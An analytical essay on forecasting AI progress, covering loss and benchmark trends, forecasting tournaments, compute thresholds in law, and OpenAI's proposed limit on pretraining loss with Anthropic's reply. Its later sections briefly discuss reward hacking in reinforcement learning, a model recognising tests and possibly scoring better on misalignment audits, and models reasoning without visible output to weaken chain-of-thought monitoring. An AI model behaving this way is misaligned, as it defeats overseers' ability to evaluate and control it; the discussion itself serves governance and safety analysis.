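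It is harder to explain why scores did not improve faster in 2026 when loss did. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed an answer on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. In their view, a model's score depends on how well it predicts text and how well it uses a long sequence of output tokens, and the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and METR's own index let models write at length, so gains in using tokens can raise scores while loss stays the same. By the same reasoning, prediction can improve rapidly without scores rising faster if gains in using tokens slow down at the same time.

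The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the second factor separately. Until someone does, the hypothesis could fit almost any combination of the two trends. The absence of a break in the scores is also less certain than it sounds. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the frontier rising 14 ECI points a year, while Ivanov cites another Epoch AI fit of 16.6. The fits differ enough that there could be a modest acceleration not yet visible in the index.

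Extending the ECI line would have predicted 2026 well, but extending OpenAI's loss curve would have produced badly wrong forecasts within months, even though both lines describe the same company's models over much of the period. The steady-trend argument therefore works better for broad measures of outcome than for any single input, because developers can make up for a stalled method by putting more effort into another.

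## How forecasters did before and after these surprises

Extrapolating a trend line fails when its slope changes, but a person can try to predict the change. Since 2021 several organisations have collected people's forecasts of AI benchmark results as numerical probabilities, which makes it possible to check whether people have become better at forecasting when methods change.

### Scoring a forecast

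A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. When they forecast a whole distribution, we can check calibration by finding the percentile at which each true result fell. Over many forecasts, a calibrated person's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, and about eight in ten results fall inside their 80% ranges. Percentiles bunched near 100 mean that the forecaster keeps predicting too low, and percentiles bunched at both ends mean that their ranges are too narrow. A forecaster who gives a range of 5% to 95% for every benchmark will seldom miss but will tell readers little, so the central estimates matter too. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt scored the first round of the Hypermind contest on both calibration and central estimates.

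Only forecasts recorded beforehand count, because impressions of what others expected are unreliable. In 2022 Steinhardt believed, from hallway conversations, that AI experts had expected even less progress than the contest's forecasters. A year later, the experts who wrote down numerical forecasts did better than the generalists. Steinhardt attributed the difference partly to who chose to write forecasts and partly to people trying harder when they will be scored. A written question also fixes the rules in advance, and in the contest's second round the rules mattered as much as any single improvement in method.

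### The second round, 2022 to 2023

On 17 July 2022, two and a half weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt registered probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt did on the day of the forecast, and was about as accurate.

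Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, so they knew more. Their range for MATH was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU score fell far outside their distribution for the second year running. In July their median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%. Steinhardt had publicly called this too low, since combining what Minerva and Chinchilla could already do would give 74.2%.

Steinhardt had also published reasons for the forecasts. For MATH, the possible improvements included larger models, more mathematical text, better chain-of-thought methods and something better than a majority vote. Steinhardt could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, to a score of about 64%. A forecast based on this list alone would have been too low, but the median forecast was above 69.6%, presumably because Steinhardt had also considered the overall pace of recent progress.

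OpenAI set the record by fine-tuning GPT-4 on mathematics. The forecast's list of possible improvements included a larger model. Steinhardt thinks much of the remaining gain came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, whereas the forecast had mainly covered improvements to chains of thought at test time. The list also left out the extra text that larger models usually train on, and the chance that a new record-holder would be weaker in some respect. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, against Minerva's 26 billion.

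The same OpenAI work included a better method of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but the method's training data broke the contest's rules. With those points, the result would probably have been above Steinhardt's median instead of below it. Within two months, GPT-4 had reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, which the contest's ban on calculators would also have excluded.

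Steinhardt correctly expected the gains on MMLU to come mostly from scale, but scale helped more than expected. One participant in the contest later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outside forecasters can therefore miss a method that already exists as easily as one that hasn't been invented yet.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

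The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in earlier contests) and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its four stages, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could not change their answers after 31 October 2022.

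By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
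| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

With a 5% cut-off, only the superforecasters' figure for the Olympiad counts as a surprise, but both groups gave every result less than an even chance. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at 1 in 32,000. They aren't independent, since the same improvements in language models raised all four, and a single mistaken assumption about those models could explain all the low forecasts.

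The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were much worse than their final ones. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had already reached 50.3%, so they gave a 95% chance that the score would rise by less than five points in two years. Many had evidently not taken Minerva's result into account, and some may have run out of time. The experts' forecasts at that stage were much higher. By the final stage the superforecasters had raised theirs, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

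Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking each group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. They would not have helped much in forecasting MATH scores in 2021, before Minerva's jump.

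### The 2025 survey and o3

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where several indicators would stand a year later. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than the public. The medians and results, from Epoch AI, were:

| Indicator | Starting point | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
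|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
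| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

About a third of respondents also gave 80% ranges. These contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue, and averaged 77% across the seven questions. That is close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters, although seven questions from one year are a small sample.

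The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 three weeks in. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 scored forecasters from before the announcement and 275 from after. On FrontierMath, the early group's median was about 30 points below the eventual result, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that o3 had passed that median before the year ended. The later group's median was about 10 points too high. The pooled median of 40% was almost exactly right because it fell between the two groups' medians.

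So o3 helped a great deal on this question, turning a miss of 30 points into a miss of 10 in the other direction. The early group knew about reasoning training, since o1-preview had been available since September, but had not seen what it could do on FrontierMath. People chose when to answer, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though probably not enough to move a median by 40 points. Some forecasters then overcorrected. In May 2025, an Epoch AI analyst expected the score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and had previously considered 75% a reasonable forecast.

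Outdated starting figures caused some of the other misses. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured o1 at 45%. If respondents had added the 27 points they expected to the correct figure, their forecast would still have been 10 points too low. Some had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The revenue figure was out of date too, because the three companies' combined revenue was nearer $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which from there would have given at most about $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

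### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's next survey closed on 25 January 2026 and cannot be scored until the year ends. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) provides more evidence from monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and the public.

The median expert surveyed in November and December 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, where earlier models had each solved one. A score from 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks, though still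 well above the 2026 forecast.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, a stricter version of METR's usual time horizon. The best model at the time had reached 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

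In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts for the panel along with other people's. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons why his forecast was too low. He had been unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He had also extrapolated scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

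The second mistake could explain much of the miss. Between November 2024 and December 2025 the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40%, so the odds of solving a problem doubled about five times in 13 months. At that rate the score would reach 88% after another nine months, while extending the rise in percentage points gives only 66%. The calculation is rough, because Epoch AI has since revised some of the problems. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated the odds would have come close to 94% without assuming any new method.

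In a survey in early 2026, superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would overtake them in 2028 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that summaries of the survey lost much of its nuance. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. Parity falls short of overtaking, so the 2028 forecast may prove only a year or so too late.

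Forecasters' largest misses were in research mathematics. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, and 22 years to produce theorems good enough for top journals, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The first forecast implied a date of about 2050. In December 2024, after o1's release, the median forecast for a Millennium problem in a similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. He also reports that AI had settled hundreds of other open problems by October. He had put the probability of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

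Forecasts of AI mathematics looked far too cautious in October, but a few months earlier, in May, they had looked slightly too optimistic. In *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, Metaculus asked 118 people how many problems from a list of unsolved problems AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. They gave about a 37% chance to two or more, and the answer was one or fewer.

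### Misses in the other direction

Forecasters have also overestimated progress outside language models and mathematics. In Steinhardt's first round, which included MATH and MMLU, they expected image classifiers to reach 70.4% accuracy by June 2022 on pictures that an attacker had subtly altered to fool them. The best system managed 66.6%. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. The median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general reluctance to believe in new technology therefore can't explain why the participants underestimated progress in AI.

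Forecasters who expected fast AI progress have also overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes very fast progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later update raised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. The survey's respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the scenario's figure.

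Prominent people who make confident public claims tend most toward over-optimism. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and by September four of the five it had settled had been too optimistic. One was Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site picks predictions for their prominence, its record is weak evidence about typical forecasters. Todd finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading "six months" from them as six to 18 months.

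GPT-4.5 was slightly above the trend for non-reasoning models, though many people remember it as worse than expected. Nobody seems to have recorded a probability distribution for its scores beforehand.

Upward surprises are also easier to remember. They usually arrive with a product launch, while a forecast that was too high is proved wrong when a date passes and nothing happens. Scoring forecasts before their end date adds to the imbalance. A forecast for the end of 2026 is already wrong if the score passed it in May, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. All the interim results from the expert panel have this bias, and so does much of Todd's October review. The misses on FrontierMath and research mathematics are too large for this bias to explain.

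### Whether forecasters learned

Forecasts were much better in 2023 and 2025 than in 2022, partly because forecasters had learned. Steinhardt listed possible sources of progress and allowed for others. The superforecasters revised their MATH forecasts after Minerva, and the 2025 respondents' ranges were about the right width, unlike the ranges from 2021.

But the forecasters changed between rounds, so a better score doesn't show that any particular group improved. The 2025 respondents were unusually bullish, which helps in a year of fast progress. They also didn't need to foresee a new kind of method. The gains of 2022 and 2023 came from larger models and refinements of techniques that were already public. The 2025 gains came largely from scaling up reasoning training, and two-thirds of the scored forecasters answered after o3's results had shown how far that training could go. The third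 who answered earlier missed FrontierMath by about 30 points, close to the size of the MATH miss in 2022. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the timing of the questions.

The expert panel's results support the same conclusion, since its medians were too low again within months of the successful 2025 survey. But the panel's members are different people, and they may have made Todd's mistake of extrapolating scores in percentage points. The 2026 survey will be a better test, because it closed a few days before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster and well before AI started solving famous open problems. If its ranges turn out as well calibrated as those of 2025, it will be the first time forecasters have done well in a year when the pace changed after they answered.

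## Forecasts and limits that allow for methods not yet known

Forecasters can't describe methods that haven't been invented, but they can estimate how often methods change and how far a change usually moves a score, or limit the forecast to existing methods. Lawmakers and companies face a similar problem when they tie rules to an amount of compute or a level of pretraining loss, because they assume that the number will keep corresponding to the same abilities as methods improve.

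### Forecasts that name their method

A conditional forecast states the method it assumes. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six forecasting approaches, fitting each to older models and checking it against newer ones. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's head-to-head comparisons of models, then estimated the score from it.

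The summary by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gives two forecasts for AI agents on each benchmark, called low-elicitation and high-elicitation. The low forecast assumes an agent that nobody has optimised and that gets no extra inference compute. The high one assumes better scaffolding, tools and prompts. For SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, the forecasts were 54% and 87%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the high forecast was about six points too high and the low one about 27 points too low. Together, the two forecasts showed how much the score depended on elicitation, which a single middle forecast would have hidden.

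In all four episodes, forecasters could easily have named the method they were assuming. A forecast that PaLM would score about 18% on GSM8K with answer-only prompts stayed correct after chain-of-thought prompting, and a forecast of loss "under Kaplan's split" would have been visibly out of date in March 2022. But stating the condition helps only if readers repeat it with the number. DeepSeek listed the costs it had excluded directly below its $5.576 million figure, and much of the press omitted that list. A conditional forecast also doesn't give the probability that its condition will hold, which is often what a planner most needs to know.

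### Adding a chance that progress speeds up

Suppose a forecaster expects an index like the ECI to rise by 14 points over the next year, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 3. The 95th percentile is 14 + 1.645 × 3 ≈ 19, so the chance of a rise of more than 19 points is about 5%.

Now add an assumed 25% chance that a new method doubles the slope, from 14 points a year to 28, at a random moment in the year. If the change comes after a fraction u of the year, the expected rise is

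14u + 28(1 − u) = 28 − 14u.

A change on the first day gives an expected rise of 28 points, a change halfway through gives 21, and a change on the last day gives 14. The expected rise exceeds 19 when u is below 9/14, or a little under eight months. So if a change happens, the chance of passing 19 is about 9/14, or 64%. The standard deviation hardly affects this, because bad luck after an early change roughly cancels good luck after a late one. Averaging over all dates gives 63.9%. The overall chance is then

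0.75 × 4.8% + 0.25 × 63.9% = 3.6% + 16.0% ≈ 20%.

The result moves in a straight line with the assumed chance, by about six points for every ten:

| Assumed chance that the slope doubles | Chance of a rise above 19 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 64% |

Allowing for the assumed doubling raises the median only from 14 to 15, but it raises the 95th percentile from 19 to about 25.5. Widening the whole distribution to a standard deviation of 6 would also give a 20% chance of passing 19, but it would give a 20% chance of a rise below 9 as well, which nothing in the example justifies. With the assumed doubling, the chance of a rise below 9 is about 4%. Progress can also slow down, but adding a 10% chance that the slope halves lowers the chance of passing 19 only from 20% to 19%.

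The size of the change matters as much as its probability. When the first reasoning models arrived, the ECI trend jumped by nearly five points and became steeper. If the assumed change brings a five-point jump along with the doubled slope, the chance of passing 19 rises to 26%. A forecast for a single benchmark needs to allow for an even larger change. Minerva raised the best MATH score by seven and a half times as much as forecasters had expected for the year, far more than a doubled slope would have covered. Doubling the slope is reasonable for an index that combines dozens of tests, because a breakthrough in mathematics raises scores on only some of them.

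Such a tail would have changed little for Chinchilla and DeepSeek-V3. Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data brought dates forward by ten months at most, and V3's cost was near the existing trend.

### How much one past case can support

The 25% is an assumption, but a forecaster could estimate it from the record. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the slope of the best ECI score nearly doubled once in about four years, which suggests roughly a 25% chance of such a change each year.

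If doublings arrive at random at a constant rate, one in four years is compatible, at the 90% level, with a yearly chance anywhere from 1% to 70%, which puts the chance of passing 19 between 5.5% and 46%. It is also unclear what to count. nostalgebraist finds one doubling at OpenAI in 2024 and one at Anthropic in late 2025. Two doublings in a little over seven company-years gives nearly the same rate, but if both came from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, they reflect one invention that reached two companies. The index has no natural unit, so a different way of converting benchmark scores into points would bend the trend line and could change how many doublings appear on it.

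However, a forecaster who leaves out the possibility of change is also choosing a base rate of zero, even though the slope has already changed once. Any assumed chance between 10% and 50% gives a result at least twice the original 5%. The four episodes are a poor source for the rate because people remember them for upsetting expectations. A fairer count would set the rule first, for instance by checking for every year since 2020 whether the slope of a named index changed by at least half.

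A forecast with a wide tail can still guide decisions, even though the 90% range in the example now runs from about 9.5 to 25.5 points. If preparing safeguards early costs a tenth as much as being caught without them, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of passing 19 points is 20% but not when it is 5%. Someone planning for the typical year can use the median.

A long tail also lowers a forecaster's score only slightly in ordinary years. A common scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave the actual result. If the rise is exactly 14, adding the tail lowers that density by about 18%. If the rise is 25, the density is 95 times higher than without the tail. The gain from one such year offsets the losses from about 22 ordinary ones. A forecaster who adds tails that are never needed will gradually score worse than one who doesn't, so it will eventually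 be clear from the record whether the width was justified.

### Early signs, and when to redo a forecast

Early signs would have helped some forecasters more than others. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI first became confident it could scale up reasoning training in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. That was more than a year before o1-preview and several months before Reuters reported on Q*. Outsiders had STaR, which suggested the right method but gave little idea of how much it would improve performance. The published evidence was much better for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek had described latent attention and a similar mixture of experts when it released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

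Small experiments gave misleading results for Chinchilla and chain-of-thought prompting. Experimenters can reduce this risk by tuning each model size separately, testing at several scales, and comparing how quickly scores improve with scale instead of the scores themselves. These precautions wouldn't have corrected the early GPT-2 test of written steps, because the steps only began to help at model sizes that few laboratories could afford to train.

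Signs like these are also much clearer in hindsight. Before R1, tree search and step-by-step grading looked at least as promising as rewarding only the final answer. A forecaster who had raised the estimate for every promising paper would have raised it too often. Forecasters can limit the error from false signs by writing down in advance which signs count and letting each one move the assumed chance by only a few points. Even developers can't read the signs reliably. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments and admits that "we are sometimes surprised by their results".

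Forecasters who can't predict a change can still decide in advance what would make them redo a forecast. Sensible triggers include a result outside the forecast's 90% range and published evidence that scores rise with an input the forecast leaves out, as OpenAI's o1 charts showed for inference compute. A narrower range causes more false alarms. If someone checks a sound forecast four times a year and the checks are independent, a 90% range would cause at least one false alarm in about 34% of years (1 − 0.9⁴), and a 98% range in about 8%.

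A trigger also takes time to work. In the example, a doubled slope adds about 1.2 points a month to the expected score, so it takes more than four months to add the five points between the median and the 95th percentile. Forecasters can react only to what companies publish. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but Cotra and Denain could not fit the break until the company released its figures in November.

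The rule would have helped most with MATH, where many superforecasters were slow to react to Minerva. It would also have prompted a new forecast soon after o1. In both cases, it would not have helped anyone who had to act before the results appeared.

### Compute limits as forecasts

A legal compute threshold implies a forecast that models above it will have abilities that call for rules and models below it will not. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

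California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use the 10²⁶ threshold, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's loss figures.

Changes in method weaken the link between compute and ability in different ways:

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better split between model size and text | A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at Hoffmann's ratio | Matches a model trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ under Kaplan's rule |
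| Elicitation | PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chain-of-thought prompting is worth over nine times the training compute on many benchmarks, and adds none |
| Reasoning training | DeepSeek-R1, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP including V3 | Matches o1 on most shared benchmarks at about a third of the EU line |
| Inference compute | o1 with 1,000 samples per problem instead of one | AIME score rises from 74% to 93% with no further training |
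| General efficiency, at three times a year | An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 | Takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2026 |

A better split of compute between model size and training data, like general gains in efficiency, lowers the compute a new model needs, so regulators can correct for both by lowering the training-compute threshold. Elicitation and inference compute make an existing model more capable without changing its training compute, so a threshold can allow for them only if it is set low enough to leave a margin. Reasoning training does count toward the threshold if the rules cover all training, as California's do, but for R1 it added only about 5% to the GPU-hours.

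Overtraining a small model so that it takes less compute to run leads to the opposite error, because the model could cross the training-compute threshold while being only as capable as a model well below it.

The EU rule is more flexible than a fixed cut-off. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, including in response to algorithmic improvements, which the Act names as a reason. The threshold is in effect a forecast conditional on current methods, with a procedure for revising it. How well this works depends on how soon the Commission notices that methods have changed.

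Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train casts doubt on both thresholds. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in one training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. That tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold.

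The great advantage of compute is still that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. If a threshold is used only to decide whose models deserve a closer look, many false alarms are acceptable as long as the first check takes little work. Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company's total research compute may therefore be a better warning than the compute used in its largest training run.

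### OpenAI's proposed limit on loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which reflects better data and architectures as well as compute. In Kaplan's restatement, developers could each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. The case for loss is that it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts. thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is "much better than just compute" because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

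According to Pachocki, written reasoning became productive at about GPT-4's level of loss, and what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once loss fell below 0.8. Pachocki matched these levels to abilities after the models existed, and only for one company's models, so they are weak grounds for predicting which abilities will appear at the next level. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, notes that Pachocki's proposal specifies neither the level of loss nor the safety milestone, and does not explain who would check compliance.

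A single limit for all companies would also require them to use the same test, since each company now measures loss on its own text. thezvi suggests starting with each company's own trend and comparing companies later.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A loss cap of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

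Ivanov's results suggest that open-weight models made about half their progress at a fixed loss. If the same were true of the leading companies, two years under a cap on loss would still bring about as much progress as one ordinary year. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and doubts that the result would carry over once post-training became the only way to improve. Lorica mentions a related worry from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to find better training methods, in which case the cap would encourage the changes that make it outdated.

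Developers can also make loss look worse on purpose. In Ivanov's extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss but can be arbitrarily capable. In a milder version, a developer could mix 10% random guessing into every prediction. This would add about −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 to the loss, as much as OpenAI's models improved in eight months of 2026. The ranking of the model's guesses would stay the same, though an auditor would probably notice the mixing.

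Kaplan's examples are harder to prove. They include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, and letting the test text drift from the format the model trained on. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a worse figure costs a company almost nothing. To lower an index like the ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

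The third problem is safety. Under a cap, companies would probably take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. As evidence that larger pretrained models are easier to align, Kaplan gives misalignment scores from automated audits of four models given the same post-training, where lower is better. From the weakest pretrained model to the strongest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are thin evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

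Pachocki warned in *An Alien Mind* that stronger pretrained models become much smarter even without writing out their reasoning, which weakens OpenAI's main method of monitoring them. Kaplan agrees but replies that the models that do the monitoring also improve. So the companies disagree partly about which is more dangerous, a model that can do more thinking without writing it out or one that has been through more reinforcement learning. Neither company has published evidence that settles the question.

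Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a broad capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. Companies would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI capabilities research.

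These additions cover reinforcement learning, but the capability index reintroduces the elicitation gap. Anthropic scored its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings, so its index favours Claude by an unknown amount. Under a limit based on the index, a company would have a reason to test its models less carefully. The index is also available only after the model exists, whereas loss gives an earlier warning. Using both measures would be harder to game than using either alone, but someone would still have to decide what to do when they conflict.

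### When AI systems help design the methods

The base rate for new methods comes mostly from a period when people designed them. Pachocki now expects AI systems to "increasingly drive their own development", which is a reason to raise the assumed chance of a change in methods.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI and not from more compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and judges from METR's investigation that it already has. The first condition is the same as the doubled slope in the example, so the event to which the forecaster gave a 25% chance may already have happened at one company.

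The public evidence is hard to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The visible trend breaks also have ordinary explanations, such as the late arrival of reasoning training at Anthropic and the research backlog that gw suspects at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how companies allocate compute. If several companies published these measurements regularly, outsiders could better separate the effect of AI from the effect of larger budgets.

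If AI doubled the rate at which slope-changing methods arrive, the yearly chance of at least one would rise from 25% to 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%, and the chance of passing 19 points would rise from 20% to 31%. A forecaster who thought this doubling and no effect equally likely would put the chance of passing 19 points at about 25%, a modest rise from 20%.

The choice of starting slope matters more. A forecaster who expects Anthropic to keep up its recent pace and stay in the lead would start from 21 points a year instead of 14, and would put the chance of passing 19 at about 75% before allowing for any new method. The best score across all companies has not sped up in the same way, so 14 is the safer starting point for now.
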